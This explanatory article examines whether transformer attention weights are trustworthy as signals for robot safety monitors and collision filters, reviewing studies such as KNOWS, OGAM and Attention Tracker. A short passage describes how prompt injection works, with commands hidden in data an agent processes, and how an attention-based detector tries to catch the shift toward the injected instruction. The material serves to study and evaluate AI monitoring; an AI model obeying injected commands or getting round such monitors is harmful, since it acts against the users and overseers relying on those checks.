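# Is attention trustworthy enough to serve as a signal in safety-critical control?

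## What is an attention weight, and how could it become a safety signal?

Attention is the operation that moves information between parts of the input in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models and many robot controllers. At each step, the network computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next stage of the calculation. Anyone who runs the model can read these weights. Researchers have begun using them while the model runs to stop a robot arm that is drifting toward the wrong object, decide which objects the arm must avoid, or reject a document that contains hidden instructions for a software agent.

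### From a picture to a set of weights

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. In text, each vector stands for a token, which is a word or a piece of one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts images into square patches and treats each patch like a word. An image of H by W pixels yields HW/P² patches of side P, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 positions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It processes patches and words together, so attention can relate the word "bowl" to the patches that show one.

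Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the operation its standard form. For each position the network computes three vectors with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The query of one position, multiplied with the key of another, gives a score for how well the two match. The scores become weights, and the weights mix the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

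Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and d is the number of entries in each key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for its row, so every weight is positive and each row adds up to 1.

Suppose d = 4, and the position where a robot model works out its next movement has the query (2, 1, 0, 1). It can draw on three patches:

| Patch | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
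|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bowl | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.67 |
| plate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.24 |
| stove | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.09 |

If the values are (1, 0) for the bowl, (0, 1) for the plate and (1, 1) for the stove, the output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33). Without the division by √4, the bowl's weight would have been 0.87. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because vectors with many entries produce large scores, which push softmax toward weights near 0 or 1. They suspected that this makes training harder.

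The weights are shares of a fixed total, so adding a fourth patch to the scene with the same key as the bowl lowers the bowl's weight from 0.67 to 0.40, even though the bowl and its match with the query have not changed.

All of this describes one row of one attention head. A layer contains several heads, each with its own matrices and therefore its own weights, and a model stacks many layers. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per attention layer. In *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) monitor a robot navigation model that has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads, and turns every camera frame into 27 × 27 = 729 image tokens. From the second layer on, each position also holds information from other positions, which earlier layers have mixed with information from its own patch.

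### Getting the weights out

Fast attention software does not normally keep the attention weights. A sequence of N positions has N² weights per head, and the plain implementation writes them all to the graphics chip's main memory and reads them back, which takes longer than the arithmetic. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) instead loads keys and values into the chip's small, fast memory one block at a time. It adds each block's contribution to the output and carries forward only a running maximum and a running sum, which it uses to correct the softmax as more blocks arrive. The output is mathematically the same, and the full set of weights never reaches main memory. For one training pass through the attention of GPT-2 medium, a language model, memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

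Engineers have continued in this direction. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, gained a few per cent over the fourth version of the method. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the documentation of a widely used model library, lists the weights as an optional output for new attention functions.

A monitor must therefore either switch the fast software off or recompute the weights it needs. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, judged the first option too slow for controlling a robot in real time. Their program saves the inputs of the attention layers during the normal run, then recomputes only one head's weights from the movement positions to the image patches. This takes 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 243 for the model itself.

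The extra computation is therefore no obstacle. But the monitor now works from reconstructed attention weights, so the reconstruction must handle positions and heads exactly as the model does, and the code that uses the weights must also be correct. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) reports an error in the public code of one attention-based detector. For some models, the error misplaced the boundaries of the text spans where the detector sums attention. The detector can still run with such an error, but it returns a different number than it would with the correct boundaries.

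### Turning weights into a signal

An attention signal condenses many weights into one number. For images the obvious candidate is the share that falls on an object. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, and Park and colleagues both compute it as

$$s_o = \sum_p a_p\, c_{p,o}$$

where $a_p$ is the attention on patch p and $c_{p,o}$ is the fraction of that patch which object o covers. A patch with weight 0.2, half covered by the bowl, adds 0.1 to the bowl's share. Large objects collect attention simply by covering more patches, and Park and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the object's area. Darwish and colleagues change $a_p$ itself: they weight attention by its gradient, a measure of how strongly the predicted movement responds to it. Their results are evidence about that combined quantity, and it takes a further test to carry them over to raw weights.

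Entropy measures how widely the weights spread:

$$H = -\sum_p a_p \ln a_p$$

Entropy is 0 when one patch has all the weight and ln n when n patches share it equally. The example with bowl, plate and stove gives 0.83, out of a possible ln 3 = 1.10. Jeong and colleagues average the entropy of three selected heads and divide it by its recent average, so that a sudden scattering of attention stands out. But entropy doesn't measure where attention falls, so a head fixed on the stove has the same entropy as one fixed on the bowl.

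For text, the usual signal compares instructions with data. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides a command in material that the model is only supposed to process, such as an e-mail. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, the detector whose code Kawasaki and Lee corrected, observed that during successful attacks certain heads shift their weight from the user's instruction to the injected one. They read the weights from the last token of the prompt, which has the most direct effect on the first word of the answer. As Kawasaki and Lee reconstruct it from the code, the signal for one head is

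$$FS = \frac{A(I)}{A(I) + A(D)}$$

with A(I) the summed weight on the instruction and A(D) the summed weight on the data. If a head places 0.30 on the instruction, 0.10 on the data and the rest on other tokens, the ratio is 0.75. If an attack changes the first two figures to 0.12 and 0.28, it falls to 0.30. The detector averages this over the selected heads.

For each of these formulas, the designer must choose the query position, the layer, the heads and the way of averaging. "The attention on the bowl" therefore has no single value in a model with a thousand heads, and two monitors on the same robot can give different results even when both work correctly.

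### From signal to action

A monitor compares the signal with a threshold and triggers an action when the signal crosses it. Because signals can fluctuate briefly, robot monitors usually wait before acting. The monitor built by Darwish and colleagues stops the robot only after the deviation has lasted three seconds, while the one built by Hung and colleagues, which screens prompts, rejects a prompt on a single reading.

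A monitor can raise no alarm before the system fails (a missed failure) or intervene in a run that would have succeeded (a false stop). In a hypothetical set of seven recorded runs, a monitor measures the share of attention on the target object and flags low values. The three failed runs have shares of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, and the four successful runs have shares of 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. A threshold of 0.28 causes no false stops but misses one failure. Raising it to 0.45 catches all three failures but causes one false stop. No threshold avoids both errors, because one successful run (0.30) has a lower share than one failed run (0.40).

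AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises how well the signal separates failures from successes, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the signal ranks a random failure as more suspicious than a random success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three failures and four successes form twelve pairs. The signal orders eleven of them correctly, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

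The AUROC does not depend on how common failures are. In a test on one robot model where about half the runs failed, Darwish and colleagues' monitor detected 58 of 67 failed runs and stopped 3 of 63 successful ones. If the same rates held for a robot that fails once in a hundred runs, then over 1,000 runs the monitor would catch about nine of the ten failures and interrupt about 47 successful runs. More than four in five of its stops would be false alarms.

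### What safety-critical control asks for

*Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applies the term "safety-critical" to systems that couple computation with physical dynamics and have safety as a major design consideration. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe if, from every starting state inside a safe set, it remains in that set at all later times. For a robot arm, the set might contain all positions in which the gripper touches nothing except its target. A software agent with access to a bank account has no physical dynamics, but one can apply the same definition to it by placing unauthorised transfers outside the set.

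An AUROC is an average over pairs of recorded cases, so it falls far short of showing that something holds for "every" case or "all" cases. How much this matters depends on how people use the signal.

Some use attention to explain an output. Vaswani and colleagues already suggested that it "could yield more interpretable models". To say that the arm moved left because of the bowl is to make a causal claim, and the evidence for it has to come from intervention: change the bowl or the weights and see whether the movement changes. (Such tests measure faithfulness, the accuracy with which an explanation reflects what determined the output.)

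To predict errors, an attention signal must separate good runs from bad ones on cases that were not used to choose the heads or the threshold. It does not have to cause anything. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* that attention can matter to a model's answers without predicting whether they are right. When they blanked the 30% of image patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in one model and 11.3 in another. Yet across 3,090 test items, the correlation between the entropy of attention and whether the answer was right was −0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero.

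An attention signal that alters movement needs to be tested with the monitor switched on, because recorded runs can't show its effects. Once the signal changes a movement, the camera sees a different scene, and the next weights come from a situation that no recording contains. A plain stop is the exception because nothing follows it, so Darwish and colleagues could reasonably work out their stops afterwards from complete recordings.

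How much authority the signal has also matters. A signal that only advises a person can be wrong fairly often, provided the person has other information and time to use it. The test is whether people decide better with the signal than without it. A signal that can add caution, for instance by stopping the robot, needs measured rates of missed failures and false alarms under the conditions of use. A missed failure then leaves the robot no worse off than it was without the monitor, as long as nobody has relaxed another safeguard because of it. A false stop wastes time and can also be unsafe, as when an arm freezes while holding a pan over a flame.

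Using attention to remove a protection is different, because an error then creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Park and colleagues' collision filter treats every object as an obstacle except the one that attention marks as the target, since the arm has to touch it. If attention wrongly marks a glass next to the target bowl, the filter stops protecting the glass. A good average success rate is therefore weak evidence for such a design. Its evaluation also needs to count how often the filter excludes the wrong object, including in cluttered scenes and scenes deliberately arranged to mislead it. When the top two objects' scores are too close, the filter excludes neither, but this does not help when the wrong object has a clear lead.

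## Which robots already act on attention, and how well does it work?

Years before Park and colleagues, researchers on self-driving cars tried using attention to single out the object that matters, at first only to explain what a car was doing. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to turn video from a car's front camera into steering commands. The network was not a transformer, but it computed attention weights over a grid of 10 by 20 image positions and scaled the image information by them.

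To check the resulting heat maps, Kim and Canny grouped the areas with high weights into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and measured whether the steering prediction got worse. On two sets of recorded driving, it did not get worse for 62% and 58% of the blobs. They attribute this to the attention stage having to pass on everything that could matter. For example, a bush where road signs often stand gets weight, but the later stages may not use it.

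*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) presents a transformer that plans the path of a simulated car from a list of nearby vehicles and route segments. The researchers added up each vehicle's attention weights over all layers and heads. They then had a rule-based program drive the car while it received data on only one other vehicle, the one with the highest total. The program kept 96.82% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.13% when it received data on only the nearest vehicle.

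That is a good result for a ranking, but it concerns the rule-based driver. PlanT learned to drive by imitating that driver, a program that brakes for one vehicle at a time. The test therefore shows that attention identifies the vehicle the rule-based driver has to account for, but it doesn't show whether that vehicle changes PlanT's own plan.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured this on the successor model, PlanT 2.0. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed one object at a time and recorded how the planned speed and path changed. Listing the same objects in a different order also changes the plan, so they counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the speed by more than 2.0 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. Reordering exceeded these limits in about 1% of cases. They then ranked the objects by summed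 attention, as Renz and colleagues had done, and flagged everything above the first sharp drop in attention.

On a straight road with one lane per direction and one relevant object, attention found that object in 98.3% of cases. In scenes with two relevant objects it found about 48% of them, which amounts to one of the two. Precision, the fraction of flagged objects that really were relevant, ranged from 18.5% to 52.0% depending on the road. These are the best values for each measure, and they come from different thresholds, so no single setting achieves both. (The strict limits lower the precision somewhat, because an object with a small influence counts as having none.)

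In one example from Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, a car approaches an intersection with its highest attention on the vehicle directly ahead, which is leaving the intersection, and the method misses a vehicle crossing the car's path. They suspect the training data is the cause, since PlanT 2.0 imitates a program that sets its speed by the vehicle in front. A car that directed its sensors only at objects with high attention would perform badly at junctions, even though it would do well in a queue.

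### A collision filter that exempts the target

KNOWS, a filter by Park and colleagues, runs beside π0.5, a publicly available VLA that controls a robot arm. KNOWS corrects each movement of the arm's hand before the arm executes it. At the start of a run, a segmentation network outlines every movable object, and KNOWS uses depth images to fit an ellipsoid around each one. After that, it updates only the ellipsoids' positions, 20 times a second.

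Attention picks the target, the one object that the filter exempts. For each object i the program computes a density over the last few frames t:

$$d_i = \frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}}{\sum_t \alpha_{i,t}}$$

Here m is the share of attention on the object and α is its visible area in pixels. Suppose that over ten frames a bowl's attention shares total 3 and its visible area totals 6,000 pixels, while a cabinet's totals are 5 and 50,000. The bowl scores 0.0005 and the cabinet 0.0001, so the bowl ranks higher even though the cabinet received more attention. KNOWS exempts the top-scoring object only if its score exceeds the runner-up's by at least a set amount.

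All of this depends on a single attention head. To find it, Park and colleagues recorded four runs, one for each task in one part of their benchmark. They ranked the heads by how much attention fell on the target while the hand was reaching and on the destination while it was placing. Only a few heads showed a strong signal. Head 3 of layer 12 ranked first, and they used it in all the main experiments.

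The positions of the obstacles then go into a control barrier function, the standard tool for keeping a system inside a safe set. It is a number h that is positive while the system is safe and reaches zero at the boundary. In continuous time the controller must satisfy

$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha(h)$$

where $\alpha$ now stands for a function that increases with h and is zero at h = 0. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly the smaller it gets, and at the boundary it may not shrink any further. KNOWS uses the version for separate time steps:

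$$h_{t+1} \geq (1-\gamma)\,h_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma \leq 1$$

For the hand and an obstacle with centres $c_R$ and $c_O$, the margin is

$$h = n^{T}(c_R - c_O) - \sqrt{n^{T}Q_R\,n} - \sqrt{n^{T}Q_O\,n}$$

The direction n points roughly from the obstacle to the hand. The first term is the distance between the centres along n, and the square roots give how far each ellipsoid, with shape matrix Q, extends in that direction. If the hand and the obstacle are balls with radii of 5 and 7 centimetres, and their centres are 20 centimetres apart, the margin is 8 centimetres. With γ = 0.25, the margin must still be at least 6 centimetres after the next step. If the policy outputs a movement of 5 centimetres straight toward the obstacle, the filter therefore allows only 2.

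When several obstacles are nearby, an optimiser looks for the movement closest to the policy's own that satisfies the inequality for every obstacle. If no such movement exists, KNOWS stops the hand.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already attached such a filter to VLAs in *VLSA* and proved that the hand can't hit the obstacle if the system has identified the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both bodies. In KNOWS, attention helps decide what counts as an obstacle, so the proof doesn't protect against attention's errors. If an object is exempted, the optimisation has no inequality to keep the hand away from it. Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical margin, which they check by counting collisions.

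### What KNOWS achieved, and what attention contributed

Park and colleagues tested KNOWS on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks that Hu and colleagues built by adding obstacles to an older benchmark. Level I has an obstacle near the target, and level II has one in the arm's path. Park and colleagues added level III, where an obstacle moves for a second and a half and then stops. Their baseline imitates filters that inspect the scene only once. It gets the obstacle's exact shape and position from the simulator at the start and never updates them. Each row below gives percentages from 200 runs per method. A run is a safe success if the robot completes the task without a collision.

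| Tasks and level | Collisions: no filter | Collisions: fixed obstacle | Collisions: KNOWS | Safe success: no filter | Safe success: fixed obstacle | Safe success: KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPATIAL I | 86.5 | 26.0 | 32.5 | 13.5 | 61.0 | 53.0 |
| SPATIAL II | 88.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 11.0 | 63.5 | 70.0 |
| SPATIAL III | 84.5 | 62.0 | 29.0 | 14.5 | 34.0 | 54.5 |
| OBJECT I | 83.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
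| OBJECT II | 72.0 | 11.0 | 17.5 | 25.5 | 80.0 | 69.0 |
| OBJECT III | 48.5 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 70.5 |
| GOAL I | 95.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 82.0 | 81.0 |
| GOAL II | 64.5 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 29.0 | 36.5 | 52.0 |
| GOAL III | 90.0 | 90.5 | 30.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 63.5 |
| LONG I | 86.0 | 32.0 | 45.5 | 13.5 | 36.5 | 35.0 |
| LONG II | 83.5 | 14.0 | 39.5 | 14.5 | 42.5 | 24.0 |
| LONG III | 82.0 | 80.5 | 34.0 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 34.5 |

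In every case, KNOWS does far better than no filter. But with static obstacles, it collides more often than the baseline in seven of eight rows. This is partly because the baseline has perfect information about the obstacle, while KNOWS has to estimate everything from images.

The gap is widest in LONG II, with 79 collisions against 28. The LONG tasks run for more steps, so there are more chances for attention to select the wrong object. But Park and colleagues don't report how many exemptions were wrong, so errors in the estimated shapes and positions could explain the gap instead.

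That count matters because the head marks the object that the policy is heading for, even if it is the wrong one. A single mistake by the policy can therefore send the hand towards the wrong object and, even when the head works perfectly, make the filter drop the constraint that would have kept the hand away. Policies do make such mistakes. When Darwish and colleagues gave OpenVLA, another robot model, 87 unfamiliar instructions in a kitchen scene, 42 of the runs involved objects that the instruction had not named.

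The headline result is that KNOWS cuts the average collision rate from the baseline's 70.8% to 26.9% when obstacles move. This drop is hard to credit to attention, because KNOWS differs from the baseline both in choosing the target by attention and in tracking where the obstacles are. A filter that protects an obstacle's starting position will fail when the obstacle moves, however well it chooses its target.

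*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that tracking can prevent many collisions without attention. A vision-language model (a model that processes images and text) names the hazard once, and a simple motion tracker then follows it. Five ellipsoids cover the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm, whereas KNOWS protects only the hand. Across six patterns of hazard motion, the filter reduced the π0.5 policy's collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27%. The filter gave less protection when its hazard estimate stayed frozen, and tracking recovered most of that loss. On a physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

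The obstacles in the two studies move differently, so the collision rates aren't directly comparable. Running the KNOWS tracker twice, once with attention choosing the target and once with a fixed, correct target, would settle how attention affects the collision rate. Attention might well be useful there, because it can follow a task in which the target changes halfway. It also lets the filter protect every object except one, while Agarwal's method protects only the hazard that the vision-language model has named.

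KNOWS barely keeps up with the robot. Its steps take an average of 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available, mostly for finding objects and measuring depth, with the policy running on a separate graphics card. A step more than 0.7 milliseconds slower than average misses the deadline.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the same head predicts success. They recorded 80 LONG runs, 44 successful and 36 failed, in which attention controlled nothing. Attention density on the correct object separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.70 over the whole run and 0.89 over the early part alone. In the early part, the plain share of attention on the object had an AUROC of 0.93. Density on the destination, which is irrelevant at that stage, had an AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing.

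So the head carries information specifically about the commanded object. But computing these scores requires specifying the correct object, and KNOWS doesn't have this information when it runs.

### Detecting a wrong turn from three heads

Jeong and colleagues use attention to detect when a mobile robot has gone off course. The robot follows written directions through a building, and its model processes the instruction together with a series of past camera frames. In a few heads, attention moves along the sentence as the robot moves along the route, so early frames correspond to early words and later frames to later words. Of these, they kept the heads whose focus differed most between runs on course and runs off course. They set the number of heads to three based on a search of 9,000 settings on training data.

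The alarm divides the heads' entropy E by its recent average, which covers ten steps:

$$R_t = \frac{E_t}{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}E_{t-i}}$$

The alarm goes off when R, the ratio of attention entropy to its recent average, stays above 0.95 for nine steps in a row. Because this threshold is below 1, the alarm goes off after nine steps even if the entropy never changes. The robot avoids it only if its entropy drops to 95% of the recent average or lower at least once in every nine steps. Although Jeong and colleagues describe the rule as a response to a sudden dispersion of attention, in effect it detects that attention has stopped sharpening. Their search over settings fits this reading, since both detections and false alarms drop rapidly when the threshold is near 1.

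A rule like this is also more likely to trigger on long runs, because it can never trigger on a run shorter than nine steps. In the runs that went off course, the robot typically stayed on the route for six or seven steps and then strayed for nine or ten. A step counter would therefore have been a useful comparison.

In environments the model knew from training, the monitor detected 44.6% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 11.7% of successful ones. In new environments, the figures were 41.9% and 9.6%. A simple rule that checks whether the robot has stopped moving detected 29.6% of failures in the new environments, with 5.9% false alarms. The attention monitor therefore catches more failures than the rule but raises more false alarms, and it still misses over half of the failures. On a second dataset with more complex instructions, detection fell to 36.1% in known environments and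 32.7% in new ones, even though Jeong and colleagues had chosen new attention heads for it.

They also report that 92.5% of the individual steps flagged in new environments were off course. This figure is high partly because they computed it only on runs that went off course at some point, and most steps in such runs are off course. In the corresponding training runs, a monitor that flagged every step would have been right 65% of the time.

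The alarm is also slow. The model takes about four seconds per step on the robot's own computer, so nine steps take more than half a minute. That may be acceptable for a wrong turn in a corridor, but it is too slow to protect against a collision.

The design's best feature is that it doesn't rely on attention to prevent collisions. Attention only determines when the robot turns back. After an alarm, a small separate network takes over and drives the robot back to its last good position, sending commands about ten times a second and avoiding obstacles with a different sensor, a laser scanner.

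In a simulated field of obstacles, this controller reached its goal in 87.3% of attempts and collided in 10.6%. A classical method that models obstacles as repelling the robot collided in only 7.8%, but it got stuck so often that it reached the goal in just 57.4%.

Jeong and colleagues show the complete system on a real robot through individual examples but report no success rate, so it is unclear whether turning back helps. They warn that the navigation model can repeat its mistake after the robot returns, because driving back does not correct the model's internal record of the journey.

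*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of how spread out attention is, for a more modest decision. Many VLAs plan a series of movements at once, and the method uses entropy to set how many of them the robot executes before the model plans again. Entropy and prediction error both rise toward the end of a plan. With that shared trend removed, the correlation between them was 0.214, so entropy accounts for less than 5% of the remaining variation in prediction error. That is enough to adjust how many movements the robot executes, but very little to base a stop on.

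### Comparing attention with a successful run

Many robot failures begin when the robot goes for the wrong object, and attention should be most useful for detecting these. *DTP* (2026), which proposes removing distracting image patches from a VLA's input, compared successful and failed runs of three models. In failed runs, more attention fell on task-irrelevant regions, most clearly when the robot began to grasp. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but a difference between averages does not show how much the two groups overlap, which determines how many errors a monitor would make.

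OGAM, the monitor by Darwish and colleagues, deals with this by tracking attention over the whole run. It groups the attention shares by each object's role in the instruction. For "put the bowl on the plate", the named objects might get 0.50 (0.30 for the bowl and 0.20 for the plate), the strongest competitor, a stove, 0.15, all other objects together 0.05 and the gripper 0.10, with the rest falling on the background. OGAM takes the square root of each of these four values so that one large share doesn't dominate. Because the values describe roles, the monitor can compare runs with different objects.

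It then compares the run with a recording of a successful one. Two good runs can differ in speed, so a comparison second by second would raise false alarms. Darwish and colleagues use dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition that may stretch either sequence but must keep the order of events:

$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The term c(i, j) is the difference between the four numbers at moment i of the run and those at moment j of the recording, and D(i, j) is the smallest total difference that any alignment gives up to that point. The monitor uses these totals to compute two scores. The on-track score measures how much the run so far differs from the opening portion of the recording that it matches best, so it rises when attention moves to the wrong object. The completion score measures whether the run already contains the full sequence. If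 a robot freezes while reaching for the bowl, it stays on track indefinitely but never completes the sequence, so the completion score shows the failure.

The monitor stops the robot if, for three seconds, either score stays too far above its usual level in successful runs. Darwish and colleagues set that limit using only successful runs, aiming to stop about 5% of them (a procedure called conformal calibration). They tested four robot models on ten kitchen tasks, each with 13 rewordings of the instruction, and gave every run 20 seconds.

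| Robot model | Failed runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Median time of a correct stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

These figures are much better than those for navigation, although the tasks are also far more uniform. To find out where the performance comes from, Darwish and colleagues removed parts of the monitor and fed other signals into the same stop rule. The next table gives the percentage of failed runs that each version stopped. False stops were between 3% and 5% for every version.

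| Version or signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention monitor | 87 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| On-track score only | 63 | 67 | 96 | 100 |
| Completion score only | 72 | 67 | 72 | 100 |
| Named objects only, with time alignment | 66 | 60 | 88 | 100 |
| All four roles, without time alignment | 69 | 73 | 60 | 100 |
| Plain attention share of the named objects | 51 | 53 | 40 | 82 |
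| The robot's commanded movements, with time alignment | 72 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Consistency between successive plans | – | 93 | 88 | 82 |
| The model's uncertainty | 15 | – | 60 | 91 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 73 | 100 | 80 | 82 |

The simplest attention signal, the share of attention that falls on the named objects, is among the weakest. On UniVLA it misses more than half of the failures. Most of the improvement comes from the competing objects, the alignment in time and the successful recording, which Darwish and colleagues added to it.

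The row for commanded movements doesn't use attention. It records the movements the model commands and compares them with a successful run in the same way. This does as well as attention on π0.5 and slightly better on UniVLA. In terms of runs, attention catches ten more failures than movements on OpenVLA, one more on OpenVLA-OFT and one fewer on UniVLA. Its advantage comes almost entirely from OpenVLA, which is also the least reliable of the four models. A team that already logs its robot's movements could get much of the benefit without access to the model's internals.

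The classifier in the last row uses hidden states, the model's vectors at each layer. It performs better than attention on OpenVLA-OFT and worse on the other three. It also needs examples of failures to train on, while OGAM needs only successes, which are usually easier to collect in a new deployment than a representative set of failures. However, OGAM's designers looked at both successes and failures when they chose the signal, and testing it on a new set of failures would show how much that helped.

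In most of the failures that OGAM did not detect, the model attended to the right object but the gripper then missed it, for example by closing in the wrong place. No threshold on this signal will catch such a failure, because the attention pattern looks like that of a success. In some of the false stops, attention had moved from the gripper to the target a second earlier than in the recording, and the monitor counted that as a deviation even though the robot was only ahead of schedule.

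All of these results come from simulation under narrow conditions. Within each task, the objects stayed in the same places and only the wording of the instruction changed. The simulator also gave the monitor exact pixel labels for each object. When Darwish and colleagues replaced these labels with the output of a segmentation network, detection fell by at most five percentage points, but they still took the gripper's outline from the simulator. When the network had to track the gripper too, detection on OpenVLA dropped from 87% to 76%.

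They also tried 87 instructions from outside the benchmark, the ones on which OpenVLA had gone wrong. None of the four models carried out any of them, including the 24 that were feasible. The monitor correctly rejected all 87 OpenVLA runs, but a monitor that rejects everything unfamiliar would have done the same. Distinguishing the two would require a robot that sometimes succeeds at an unfamiliar task, which none of these models did.

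## Do attention weights show which inputs decided the output?

Detection rates can't show what caused a robot's movement. If OGAM stops a robot after attention has moved from the bowl to the stove, an engineer can't conclude from those rates that the stove made the arm go wrong. Since 2019, researchers in language processing have argued over whether attention weights can support this kind of inference, mostly using text classifiers far smaller and simpler than today's robot models.

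In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models to classify film reviews, news, tweets and hospital discharge notes, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer gave each hidden state a weight, and the output depended on the weighted sum. For comparison, they trained a simpler model in which each hidden state depended only on its own word.

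"Attention is not Explanation" tested two things that should be true if the weights show which words are responsible for a prediction. Words with high weights should also rank high on other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither held consistently in the BiLSTM.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word (they held the attention weights fixed while computing it). Leave-one-out removes a word, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. To compare the rankings they used Kendall's τ, which, leaving ties aside, is

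$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

C is the number of word pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number that appear in opposite orders. Four words form six pairs, so two rankings that differ on one pair have a τ of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure, with a range where the average differs between the two predicted classes.

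| Task | BiLSTM: gradient | BiLSTM: leave-one-out | Simple model: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings order just over two thirds of the pairs the same way, compared with half by chance. The rankings agree much more closely for the simple model, and Jain and Wallace suspect the BiLSTM's agreement is lower because it mixes information across words. Its hidden state for "was" may contain information from "waste" a few words away, so a weight on "was" needn't reflect the importance of "was" itself.

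This test assumes that the other measures are a good standard. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2021) checked that assumption by comparing five other explanation methods with each other and with attention. On a BiLSTM, the other methods agreed with each other fairly well (an average τ of 0.43) and with attention poorly (0.18), so the original contrast holds for that model. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, they agreed with each other less (0.11) than with attention (0.17). Low agreement on the transformer is therefore not evidence against attention in particular, since every method would fail the same test.

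*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, recommends asking people whether an explanation matches their intuition. That tests how convincing the explanation is. A person may well find it convincing that a robot was looking at the bowl, even if the arm moved for another reason.

### Removing the inputs with the highest weights

A more direct test is to remove a highly weighted input and see whether the decision changes. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this with models that sort questions by topic or predict the rating in a review. They set one attention weight to zero and scaled up the others so the weights still summed to 1. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the first raises the others to 0.75 and 0.25.

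In models that weigh whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed only about 9% to 14% of decisions, depending on the dataset. This is surprisingly low, because the inputs typically had ten or fewer sentences. The top sentence nearly always affected the output more than a random one, but even when the two sentences' weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

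One reply is that texts contain redundant information. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Removing one of them then does not change the decision, even if the model used it, so an unchanged decision is weak evidence that an input was irrelevant.

Serrano and Smith removed inputs in order of attention weight until the model's decision changed, then repeated the procedure in order of gradient. An order that puts the most important inputs first should need few removals. In every model whose hidden states mix information from several words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Ordering inputs by the product of weight and gradient often reduced the number of removals slightly further, which supports OGAM's choice of gradient-weighted attention over raw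 weights.

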